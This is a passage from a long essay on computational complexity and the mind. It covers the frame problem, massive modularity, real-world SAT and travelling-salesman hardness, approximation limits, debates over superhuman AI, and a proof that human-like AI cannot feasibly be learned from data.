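Fodor's version of the problem, which he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", remains after logicians have solved theirs. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it has to work out which of its many beliefs the action affects. The position of the cup has changed and the temperature of the room hasn't, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Most programs of this kind update only what the action directly concerns, so a robot that wasn't considering the spoon would get its position wrong. Telling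 the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't solve this, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to consider filling the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to consider the newly bare patch of shelf. A designer who writes rules for recognising each context then needs further rules for deciding which features of the context count.

It is less clear that finding the relevant beliefs is an intractable problem. At van Rooij's illustrative 10,000 steps a second, one pass through the 2.3 million items in Cherniak's estimate of a person's mental stock would take just under four minutes. Comparing every pair would take about eight years. Both tasks are tractable in the technical sense, and only something like examining every combination of beliefs would take exponential time. Search engines can search billions of pages and find every one that mentions both "banana"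 and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. The encyclopedia gives this example and replies that the hard part is realising that bananas and mandolins matter to the question. That is a fair answer, but it changes the complaint from "this would take too long" to "nobody knows a procedure for this". Ignorance of a procedure is a weaker reason for pessimism than a proof of hardness, and a working program, such as a large language model, could remove it.

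Others have denied that human thought is as holistic as Fodor believed. The AI researcher Drew McDermott observed that people often miss consequences of their actions that they had all the information to foresee. Fodor answered that human error doesn't explain where people draw the line between what they consider and what they ignore. Carruthers objected that Fodor's evidence comes mostly from the history of science, which is a poor guide to individual thought because science is a social enterprise with a great deal of outside support.

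Sperber suggests how a mind could be sensitive to context through small, local steps, without any of its parts surveying the context. Many modules could respond to a given input, but the mind lacks the resources to run them all. For example, someone who sees a wet street in the morning normally infers that it has rained, but on the first of the month the council washes the streets. If the person has both the date and the wet street in mind, the belief about street-washing becomes more salient, wins processing resources and blocks the usual inference. Sperber concedes that this is only a vague line of research, and he doesn't show that salience would pick out the right belief often enough. But Fodor's argument depends on such mechanisms being impossible, and he hadn't considered this one.

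### General ability from specialised parts

Massive modularity, if true, would not rule out general-purpose intelligence, because general-purpose intelligence is an ability and massive modularity is a claim about the parts that produce it. The difficulty for its defenders is explaining how specialised parts could together produce that ability. For example, people can think about horses, then about beliefs, and then wonder why they are thinking about both. Neither a module for animals nor a module for minds would produce that last thought on its own.

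Carruthers answers that language joins the outputs of the other modules. People can report on any subject, so the language system must already receive material from all the modules, and grammar allows the speaker to combine it in a single sentence. His main evidence comes from experiments on how animals and people find their bearings. Researchers showed rats food in a corner of a rectangular enclosure, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls, even when a strong scent or a pattern on one wall distinguished the two. Children under six or seven do the same in a room with one coloured wall. Adults use the colour, but they rely on shape alone if they have to repeat a stream of speech while they search. Repeating a complex rhythm doesn't have this effect.

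The result fits the idea that language brings shape and colour together, though it comes from one task, and finding a corner is very different from writing a novel. Carruthers himself acknowledges a further difficulty, which is that people draw new conclusions from their combined thoughts, and this seems to require something that reasons across subjects. He calls his view "moderately" massive modularity. It leaves a non-modular arena for thought, which modules produce by working together.

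### Samuels's objections

Samuels accepts for the sake of argument that a blank slate could never have coped with Pleistocene life, but he denies that the mind must therefore be made of modules. It might instead have general reasoning mechanisms and a large innate stock of knowledge about particular subjects, such as physical objects, numbers, plants and other people. He calls this the Library Model, comparing the innate knowledge to specialised books used by a general-purpose reader.

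He argues that Cosmides and Tooby use "domain-general" in two senses. It can describe a mechanism that isn't dedicated to one subject, or, more narrowly, one that also has no innate knowledge of any subject. Their premise that a general mechanism lacks content is true only in the second sense. A mechanism that is general in the first sense could know innately that incest is a mistake, and could even know Hamilton's rule.

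The same goes for combinatorial explosion. If the forager's knowledge rules out eight of the ten actions at each step, only 4,096 of the trillion twelve-step plans remain. That number is the same whether the knowledge is in a foraging module or in a library that a general mechanism consults. The growth is still exponential in both cases, since two options at each step give about a trillion forty-step plans. Cosmides and Tooby come close to conceding that the location of the knowledge doesn't matter, because their conclusion allows for mechanisms that merely "operate over domain-specific representations".

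Samuels argues that evidence from brain disorders doesn't settle whether the mind has specialised modules or a general reasoner that draws on specialised bodies of knowledge. In a standard test of understanding false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. Most four-year-olds pass. In the studies Samuels reviews, autistic adolescents and adults often had considerable difficulty even when their IQs were in the normal range, while people with Williams syndrome, whose average IQ is in the 50s or 60s, routinely passed. Defenders of modules infer that there is a module for understanding minds, which autism damages and Williams syndrome spares. But damage to a specialised body of knowledge would produce the same pattern. People with Williams syndrome also failed some harder tests of the same ability, which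 might be because the module is partly damaged or because the knowledge is intact but the general reasoner using it is weakened.

Samuels (2005), in *The complexity of cognition*, responds to the tractability arguments by arguing that encapsulation isn't the only way to make a mental process feasible. A process that can access every belief doesn't have to consult them all. It can follow an index, look first at whatever came up recently, or stop as soon as it finds a good enough answer.

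Encapsulation doesn't guarantee feasibility. The rules of Go fit on a page or two, so a Go module would need hardly any database, yet deciding who can force a win on boards of arbitrary size is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. In vision, encapsulation can even make a task infeasible. Tsotsos's model of visual search became feasible only once he let it use higher-level knowledge. The argument for modules conflates how much information a process can reach with how long it runs.

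### Carruthers's reply and the word "module"

Carruthers responds by weakening the definition of a module. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he uses the arguments for modularity to decide what the word should mean, and finds that they support a weaker notion than Fodor's, one that doesn't require modules to be encapsulated. His 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind* emphasises frugality. Fodor's modules can never use most of what a person believes, whereas Carruthers's leave most of it unused on any given occasion but might use any particular belief on some occasion. A rule of thumb that can search all of memory but stops at the first useful item would meet Carruthers's standard but not Fodor's.

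This reply incorporates Samuels's point about feasibility, but critics complain that it leaves little of the original thesis. *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (Wilson 2008) criticises Carruthers's conception of modularity, among other targets. Samuels later warned that such a move risks "leaching the hypothesis of its content", since hardly anyone disputes that the mind has parts with different functions. Rich and colleagues add that giving up encapsulation also means giving up the guarantee of tractability.

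Carruthers has an answer to the charge that his thesis is empty. He starts from the everyday sense of "module", as in a hi-fi system whose tape deck works without the CD player. The claim that the mind divides into parts like this, with separate evolutionary histories, is substantial. But the support for it comes from evidence about child development and brain damage. The tractability argument no longer adds much, because a single general reasoner that stops searching early also needs little computation.

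### Moving the difficulty to evolution

Massive modularity depends on evolution, or some other process, to fit the modules to the problems they solve. Rich and colleagues asked how hard that fitting is, both for massive modularity and for two other theories that try to make thinking feasible and also depend on evolution. Resource-rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend, says that people choose as well as they can once the time and effort of thinking are weighed against the benefit. Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox is a collection of simple heuristics that each do well enough in the right setting.

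Both theories have to explain how heuristics are chosen. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that an optimisation problem becomes more demanding when it also has to account for the time and effort of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths reply that for most decisions evolution has already produced a good mechanism, so people don't have to solve the problem themselves. Gigerenzer's theory also relies on evolution to supply the heuristics and match each one to its setting.

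Rich and colleagues turned this job into a computational problem. The input describes an environment and the kind of mind that has to fit it:

- a set S of situations, a set of mental representations and a set of actions;
- a fixed perception function p, which turns each situation s into a representation p(s) and may make different situations look alike;
- a function m, which scores the actions taken in a situation from 0 (as bad as possible) to 1 (as good as possible);
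- a class of possible architectures, each with a cost, where an architecture C turns a representation into one or more actions;
- a minimum average score v, which must be above zero, and a maximum cost d.

The output is an architecture C from the class that costs no more than d and scores well enough on average:

(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v, where the sum runs over all the situations s in S.

This is a search for the best possible mind when v is as high as the environment allows, and for one that is good enough when v is low. Each theory corresponds to a different class of architectures. Representations are strings of n bits, and both frugality and encapsulation mean ignoring all but a small number k of those bits.

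| Theory | Architectures in the class | Using the architecture | Finding the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | One function, which uses only k bits | Tractable | Intractable |
| Massive modularity | Several functions, which use k bits each but may cover all n between them | Tractable | Intractable |
| Resource-rationality | One tractable function, with costs that differ between architectures | Tractable | Intractable |
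| Classical rationality | One function, which always picks the best action | Intractable | Tractable |

For massive modularity, they also limit the number of modules relative to the number of situations. Without this limit, a "mind" could be a giant lookup table with a module for every few situations it might meet.

The three proofs of intractability are reductions from an NP-hard problem, Exact Cover by 3-Sets. For example, a teacher on a school trip might have 30 pupils, ten rooms with three beds each, and a list of trios willing to share. The teacher has to choose ten trios from the list so that every pupil gets exactly one bed. Rich and colleagues show how to quickly translate any problem of this kind, with any number of pupils, into the problem of finding a suitable toolbox, set of modules or resource-rational mind. All three searches are therefore NP-hard too, and intractable if P ≠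 NP.

The result for classical rationality is the opposite, because a short program can list every combination of actions and pick the best, and the program stays the same length however complicated the world becomes. Evolution would only have to supply that program. But an animal that ran it couldn't finish planning in time to survive, so being easy to evolve doesn't count in the theory's favour, and Rich and colleagues don't claim that such minds evolved. They argue that the other three theories make thinking tractable by leaving the hard computation to evolution, and that nobody has shown how evolution could do it.

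### Whether the theorem constrains actual evolution

One objection is that evolution isn't an algorithm looking for a solution. Rich and colleagues answer that they treat it as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and that random search can't get past the limits on tractable computation. They cite Valiant and the biologist Artem Kaznatcheev, who have both applied complexity theory to evolution. They add that bringing in cultural evolution wouldn't help, since the limit applies to random processes in general. Their reply meets the objection, provided that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable, which no one has proved.

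Evolution may have faced an easier problem than the one in the theorem. According to the theorem, no feasible process finds a suitable architecture in every possible environment that has one, including environments that a mathematician constructs out of rooming lists. Our ancestors lived in a small number of environments, and those may have been easy ones. Evolution also did not have to succeed, whereas the formal problem requires an answer whenever one exists. Most lineages have died out, and a species that failed to find a good set of modules would have died out too.

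Natural selection also has no fixed threshold like v. An animal has to do better than its rivals, and small improvements to a poor mind can spread through a population even if the result never comes near v. So the theorem doesn't show that modular minds couldn't have evolved, or even that they were unlikely to.

Rich and colleagues make a weaker claim. They acknowledge that we rarely know how evolution proceeded, but argue that a psychologist who says evolution has already solved the problem must still explain why the search was feasible. If the theorem is right, the explanation can't be that specialised minds that need little computation are easy to find in general. It has to involve the environments in which those minds evolved. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that the tasks creatures face tend to be ones they can solve, but they admit that this isn't yet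 an explanation.

They doubt that evolution made all of cognition tractable by design. They think it more likely that evolution did this only in part and left minds able to configure their own strategies flexibly. That ability sounds much like the general-purpose mechanism that Cosmides and Tooby set out to exclude.

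## Worst-case hardness and the problems that actually occur

Experiments can partly settle whether the world is as "friendly" as Rich and colleagues suspect. An NP-hardness proof doesn't show how common the hard instances are, but researchers can find out by collecting or generating instances and timing a program on them. Computer scientists have done this for several problems like the ones in the intractability arguments. Their results bear on the premise that a general-purpose mind must solve such a problem in full, because they show how far a system can get without doing so.

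### Satisfiability and its hard band

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the general form of 3-SAT, with conditions of any length. Many other tasks can be translated into it. To turn a planning problem into SAT, a program creates a true-or-false variable for every fact and every action at every time step, then adds conditions stating what each action requires and changes. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes timings that Jussi Rintanen published for this approach in 2012. One problem from a standard set about satellites became a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million conditions. The number of possible settings of those variables has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner took 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, to find a setting that met every condition, and it never had to undo a guess. He described such cases as extreme and said that more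 typical formulas had fewer than 2 million variables.

This formula's limit of 20 time steps helped, because it rules out plans too long to write down. But planning is NP-hard even with such a limit.

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values the guess forces, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a new condition forbidding that combination. If three guesses caused the contradiction, the new condition rules out an eighth of all possible settings, however many other variables there are.

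Clause learning still takes exponential time on some formulas. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 has a better worst-case guarantee, and it also counts the variable settings that satisfy a formula, as Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But he predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat clause learning on practical problems.

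Researchers generate formulas at random to get hard ones reliably. Each condition in a random 3-SAT formula involves three variables and rules out one of the eight ways of setting them. With n variables and m conditions, the average number of settings that satisfy every condition is 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ, which drops below one when there are more than about 5.19 conditions per variable. In experiments, the switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable formulas comes earlier, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull the average up. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that running times peak near that point. Formulas with far fewer conditions have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, and in formulas with far more it soon runs into contradictions.

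Inside this narrow band, even small formulas can be very hard. In 1997 Selman and two colleagues challenged the field to prove that a random formula of this kind with 700 variables had no solution, which nobody did until 2001. Rintanen's satellite formula had 28,000 times as many variables. Proving that no solution exists is harder than finding one. By 2002 physicists had a method that found solutions to random formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables at 4.2 conditions per variable, just below the switch.

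Formulas from real applications seem to have structure that random ones lack. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Selman reported in 2003 that a logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a "backdoor" of 12 variables. There are only 4,096 ways to set those 12, and once they are set correctly, simple inference determines the rest. This resembles fixed-parameter tractability, with the backdoor's size as the small parameter. But the 12 variables aren't known in advance, and nobody has fully explained why clause learning works so well.

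The travelling salesman problem shows the same gap between finding an answer and proving it best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was within a hundredth of one per cent of the best. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. A delivery firm that had used the route from the first day would have lost nothing by not having the proof. Gwern gives 85,900 cities as the largest instance solved exactly, and mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007.

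### Line drawings and small neural networks

Seeing a solid shape in a line drawing is an example closer to what brains do. In 1971, David Huffman and Max Clowes independently devised a scheme for labelling each line as a convex edge, a concave edge or the outline of a surface that hides something behind it. An outline can face either way, so there are four labels. A drawing of a cube has nine lines and therefore 4⁹, or 262,144, possible labellings. If every corner of every object joins exactly three flat faces, most of these are physically impossible. Across the four basic shapes of junction, there are 208 ways to label the lines at a single junction, and only 18 of them can occur. Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that labelling a whole drawing using only those 18 is NP-complete.

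In 1998, Pietro Parodi and colleagues, including Tsotsos, generated random scenes of such objects and timed several labelling methods on them. For the typical drawing, a well-guided search took time roughly proportional to the number of junctions, because each junction rules out labels at its neighbours. People don't usually see scenes of random blocks, so the experiment doesn't measure human vision directly, but it shows that the NP-completeness proof gives little reason to expect vision to be slow.

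People also don't seem to solve this problem in full. The "impossible trident" has three round prongs at one end and a two-pronged block at the other. Most people see solid parts wherever they look, and realise the object is impossible only when they compare the two ends. A visual system that had to find a consistent labelling before it saw anything would see no solid parts.

Training even a tiny neural network looks hard. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network with n inputs and three units, two that read the inputs and a third that combines their outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes the network answer every example in a given list correctly. Their reduction starts from a problem like dividing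 pupils between two buses so that no troublesome group on a list travels all together. Each pupil becomes an input, and the two units that read the inputs correspond to the buses.

In the same paper, Blum and Rivest describe another small network that is NP-hard to train, and show that a more powerful one can fit the same examples in polynomial time. The more powerful network also receives the product of every pair of inputs, which for 100 inputs means about 5,000 extra numbers. The difficulty comes from requiring a network that is barely large enough to fit the examples.

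Engineers usually don't insist on this. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and it fitted every label. Random labels teach a network nothing useful about new photographs, so fitting them overcomes only the obstacle that Blum and Rivest identified. It doesn't show how much data and computation a network needs to do well on new cases.

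In all these examples, a system does something useful without solving the NP-hard problem in full. Anyone who argues that a general-purpose mind must solve SAT, planning or network training therefore has to explain why a mind would need to solve every instance when engineers don't. They can't assume that the hard instances are the ones that come up. But the examples don't show that the instances a mind meets are easy, either. Researchers learned only by measurement that satellite schedules are easy for a solver and random formulas with 700 variables are hard. No one has made such measurements across the whole range of problems a person meets in a lifetime.

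### When approximate answers are hard too

Many psychologists say the brain only approximates, but that leaves open how hard the approximate problem is. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij worked this out for Bayesian models of thought in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. As Besold and Robere summarise the result in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (2013), finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations is NP-hard, and it stays intractable when an approximate answer will do.

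Cooper's reduction from 3-SAT shows why approximation does not always help. A method that always came within a factor of a thousand of the true probability would have to return zero when that probability was zero and a positive number otherwise. In Cooper's network, that is enough to solve 3-SAT.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard even with a fixed error allowed, say five percentage points either way. A program can estimate an event's probability by simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often the event happens. But a person who reasons from evidence wants to know how probable the event is given what they have observed, so the program has to discard every simulation that disagrees with the observations. If the observations had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring together, it would almost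 certainly discard all 10,000.

In 1997 Dagum and Luby showed that a randomised method can quickly approximate the answer if none of the probabilities in the network's tables is very close to zero and only a few variables have been observed. Cooper's network doesn't meet these conditions, because its checking nodes have probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A psychologist who claims that people approximate Bayesian reasoning could therefore ask whether the probabilities people use avoid near-certainty. Without a restriction of this kind, saying that the brain approximates doesn't explain how it avoids intractability. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that brains may well use the approximate methods their opponents propose, and deny only that proposing one answers the intractability objection. Besold and Robere want to apply the same standard to AI. They suggest that designers should require their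 models of mental abilities to be fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in practice.

Problems differ greatly in how well fast methods can approximate them:

| Problem | Best guarantee a polynomial-time method can give, if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|
| Shortest tour of points on a flat map | Within any fixed percentage of the shortest |
| Splitting a network in two so as to separate as many linked pairs as possible (Max Cut) | About 87.8% of the best possible |
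| Meeting as many 3-SAT conditions as possible, with three different variables in each | 87.5% of the best possible |
| Cheapest tour with arbitrary prices between cities | None, not even within a factor of a million |

The first and last rows are both versions of the travelling salesman problem. On a flat map, a detour through a nearby town can add only a little distance, and this restriction makes good approximation possible. In the third row, the best guarantee only matches the average result of tossing a coin for each variable, which meets seven in eight conditions. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that improving on this is NP-hard.

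The figure for Max Cut has only recently become a theorem. It follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and OpenAI proved in October 2026. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains the conjecture as a problem about colouring networks, but the same problem can be described as seating wedding guests. Each rule links two guests and specifies, for each table where the first might sit, the one table where the second must sit. If all the rules can be met at once, the planner can easily find a seating by trying one guest at each table in turn and following the rules from there. The problem becomes hard when almost all the rules can be met at once. The conjecture implies that, with enough tables, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a wedding where some seating meets 99% of the rules from one where no seating meets more than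 1%. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), such problems can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation would do.

A result by Prasad Raghavendra makes the conjecture important well beyond seating plans. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that, if the conjecture is true, semidefinite programming is the best available technique for many different problems. One is Max Cut, in which an employer, for example, might want to divide the staff into two teams so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. Semidefinite programming gives each person an arrow in a many-dimensional space and turns the arrows so that feuding pairs point as far apart as possible. It then cuts the space in two at random through the centre and makes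 each side a team.

A pair whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2 in the first step and ends up on different teams with probability θ/180°. That probability is always at least 0.878 times the score, and the ratio is lowest at about 134°. On average, the method therefore separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division would. Before October 2026, theorists had proved that it was NP-hard to guarantee more than about 94.1%, but nobody knew whether this was also true of guarantees between the two figures. The new theorem settles the question. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who says OpenAI's paper also contains proofs that bypass the conjecture for Max Cut and all problems of this type. Two months earlier, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* had listed a similar AI result for the problem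 of finding the closest point to a given target in a many-dimensional lattice.

The Unique Games theorem makes it harder to claim that good-enough answers are always quick to find, but it is another worst-case result. In 2008, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that a fast method finds good solutions to the Unique Games problem itself when the rules link everyone closely together, as they do in most random networks with enough links. So the theorem doesn't show that a typical seating plan or mental task is hard to do well.

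### What hardness limits above the human level

Some writers accept that minds can be as capable as people but use complexity theory to argue that they can't be much more capable. In a short passage of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh used it against the idea that machines will redesign themselves and become exponentially more intelligent. He argued that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster still. If a task takes n! steps, going from 20 items to 21 multiplies the work by 21, and a computer that doubles in speed every two years would need almost nine years to absorb the extra item. Walsh granted that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI relies on heuristics, but he answered that heuristics have limits too and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable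 to solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately".

The Unique Games theorem supports him on that last point, at least for the worst instances. But these limits apply to people too, so we can't infer from them how far a machine could surpass people. Walsh expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that a runaway increase in intelligence would follow. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones people have.

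Gwern's main target is a stronger argument, which he draws partly from the technologist Ramez Naam. According to this argument, most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Its rewards would be only slightly greater, and these gains would never add up to much. In Naam's example, designing a mind of intelligence x takes x² units of effort. A machine of intelligence 2, twice that of the team that built it, could then design a mind of intelligence √2, only about 70% as intelligent as the machine. Gwern objects that the machine could copy itself, and that Naam assumes it will never get more computing power.

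He also argues that small advantages can have large effects. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes. In chess, the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen. By the standard formula, Komodo's expected score would be about 94% per game. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Komodo has this advantage even though perfect play on arbitrarily large boards is intractable for both players.

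Gwern is less convincing on raw speed. He says that faster hardware and better code can let an agent double its input size or increase it tenfold. That is true when the work grows slowly with input size, but a thousandfold speed-up lets a method that takes 2ⁿ steps handle only about ten more items. On exponential tasks, the best agent solves only slightly larger problems, as Naam's side says. Gwern's argument depends on such tasks being less common than Naam supposes, or on a small advantage mattering a lot.

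Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems would never run out of work, because some mathematical problems will always challenge computers. Finding proofs is hard in general. Fortnow notes that a fast method for NP problems would find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof wasn't too long. In 2022, Fortnow still thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. The general hardness of proof search didn't stop AI from solving problems that no mathematician had solved, though it may help explain why AI failed to solve the rest.

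A commenter on the LessWrong version of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* sensibly treats complexity as a decent rule of thumb for ability, especially when it is measured by the average-case difficulty of getting an approximate answer. That measure would correctly predict trouble with random formulas of 700 variables and none with delivery routes. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in denying that we can learn anything practical from complexity theory about the bounds on AI or human capabilities.

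Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He also repeats his earlier claim that, on some hard problems, better answers will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence. The history of matrix multiplication, which is at the heart of most AI computation, suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least about tractable problems. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. People had cut the exponent to about 2.37 by finding cleverer methods, and OpenAI's models have now used a better idea to cut it to 9/4, or 2.25. According to Fakti.bg, a later OpenAI paper gives 9/4 as the exact value, which would mean that no method can go lower. That would limit any mind, however intelligent,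 but multiplication would still be tractable.

Fortnow now asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. Codes are an exception because cryptographers look for problems whose typical instances are hard and then choose keys at random, so a code-breaker can't count on getting an easy instance the way a delivery firm usually can. Nobody selects the problems that arise in nature for their difficulty, but rivals sometimes set hard problems on purpose. Hardness is therefore more likely to limit a very capable mind when it faces an intelligent opponent than when it plans a route or studies a disease.

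## The theorem that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

Engineers who train an AI system on records of human behaviour are trying to recover whatever rule produces that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable, and they offer a proof. Responding to AI companies that describe human-level AI as inevitable and close, they quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" and argue that even if such a system is possible, nobody may be able to build it.

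### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Each of her examples pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She can draw examples freely and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to use the examples to produce a program that behaves roughly as people do.

The imagined engineer works under better conditions than any real one. Her examples contain no errors and come from exactly the right range of situations, whereas companies train largely on material scraped from the internet, often without knowing what situation prompted it. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation. The program people run would therefore be suitable, and many others might be too. They argue that if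 the task is intractable for her, it must be at least as hard for everyone else. That follows only if every difference between her task and the real one makes hers easier.

They call the formal version of her task AI-by-Learning. It has these ingredients:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | A situation, as a string of n bits | A chess opponent storms out of the room |
| b | A behaviour, as a string of m bits | Following the opponent |
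| B | All 2ᵐ possible behaviours | Everything from following to singing |
| Bₛ | The behaviours people might show in situation s | Following, waiting, packing up the board |
| D | The distribution the examples come from, which fixes how often each pair (s, b) occurs | People follow more often than they pack up |
| A | An algorithm that responds to s with a behaviour A(s) | A trained neural network |
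| K | The greatest length allowed for a program that carries out A | The memory Dr. Ingenia has |

Given K and a way of drawing examples from D, Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of length at most K that meets this condition with probability at least δ(n):

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a newly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat that rate. For example, m = 10 gives 1,024 possible behaviours. If people might show 16 of them in any given situation, random choice succeeds 1.56% of the time.

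δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they are non-negligible, meaning that for some fixed d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. With n = 100 and d = 2, the margin is 0.01 percentage points, so a program that acted like a person 1.57% of the time would pass. A learning method that produced such a program once in 10,000 attempts would succeed.

Dr. Ingenia's programming language must also be able to express at least simple neural networks or logic circuits, which excludes systems too weak to have any chance of success. The language can be limited to programs that run in polynomial time, so the theorem is about how hard it is to find a human-like program rather than to run one. Van Rooij needed to allow this limit because a proof that relied on human-like programs being slow would have contradicted her own tractable cognition thesis.

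### A perfect rule or no usable rule

To prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. They describe it as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human thought. Its input is a size limit k and a way of drawing examples, each of which is a string x of n bits with a yes-or-no label. Whoever solves it knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

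- In the perfect case, some fast program of at most k bits gives the right label every time.
- In the chance case, no program of at most k bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), however long it runs. Here c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin in the chance case is less than one in 10³⁰. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are almost as far apart as they could be. This answered a question about learning programs that Ker-I Ko had raised some thirty years earlier. Ko had also shown that the most common style of proof in complexity theory could not answer it.

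Hirahara's proof hides a different problem inside the examples. The problem is like finding the smallest group of staff who can open an office safe, given a rule built from "and" and "or", such as "Ann and Bo, or else Cy, Dee and Eve". This is NP-hard when there are many staff and the rule is complicated.

To turn the safe into a learning problem, give each of the five people a random password of 10,000 bits. Then make each example as follows:

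1. Toss a coin to get a secret bit, which will be the label.
2. Split the secret into five shares, so that any authorised group can work it out from its members' shares and any other group learns nothing. For Ann and Bo, one way is to give Ann a random bit and give Bo the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1.
3. Lock each share with its owner's password. A locked share is 10,000 fresh random bits followed by one more bit. The password picks out some of the random bits, and if an odd number of those are 1s, the last bit is the share flipped. Otherwise it is the share itself.
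4. Put the five locked shares together to make x, which has 50,005 bits.

A program that contains Ann's and Bo's passwords can unlock their shares and give the right label every time. It needs 20,000 bits for the passwords and some more for instructions, so it fits within a limit of 25,000 bits, and this is the perfect case. If the safe opens only when all five people agree, a program of 25,000 bits has no room for all five passwords. With fewer passwords it can only guess, so this is the chance case. A small program can predict the labels only if a small group can open the safe. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether a small group can open the safe.

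The difficult part of the proof is showing that no small program can get around this by storing a clever summary of the passwords. Hirahara shows that none can, essentially because random passwords can't be compressed. The problem is easy with five people, because someone could check all 31 possible groups, but with 500 people there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ groups to check.

Because the passwords are random, the reduction is a randomised procedure. Proving Perfect-vs-Chance intractable therefore requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no fast randomised method solves every NP problem with only a small chance of error. Most theorists believe this too.

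### From a learner to a contradiction

Van Rooij and colleagues show how a fast learning method M that solved AI-by-Learning could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Each string x becomes a situation, each label becomes a behaviour, and the size limit k becomes K. There are two behaviours and only one is right, so random choice succeeds half the time.

In the example of the safe, suppose M guarantees that at least one run in 100, on average, produces a program with an accuracy of 55% or more. The procedure goes like this:

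1. Run M on examples from the safe, with a limit of 25,000 bits. If M hasn't finished within its promised time, stop it and count the run as a failure.
2. Test the resulting program on 10,000 fresh examples and count how many labels it gets right.
3. Do this 500 times, with new examples each time.
4. Keep the program with the best score.
5. If it got more than 5,250 labels right, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

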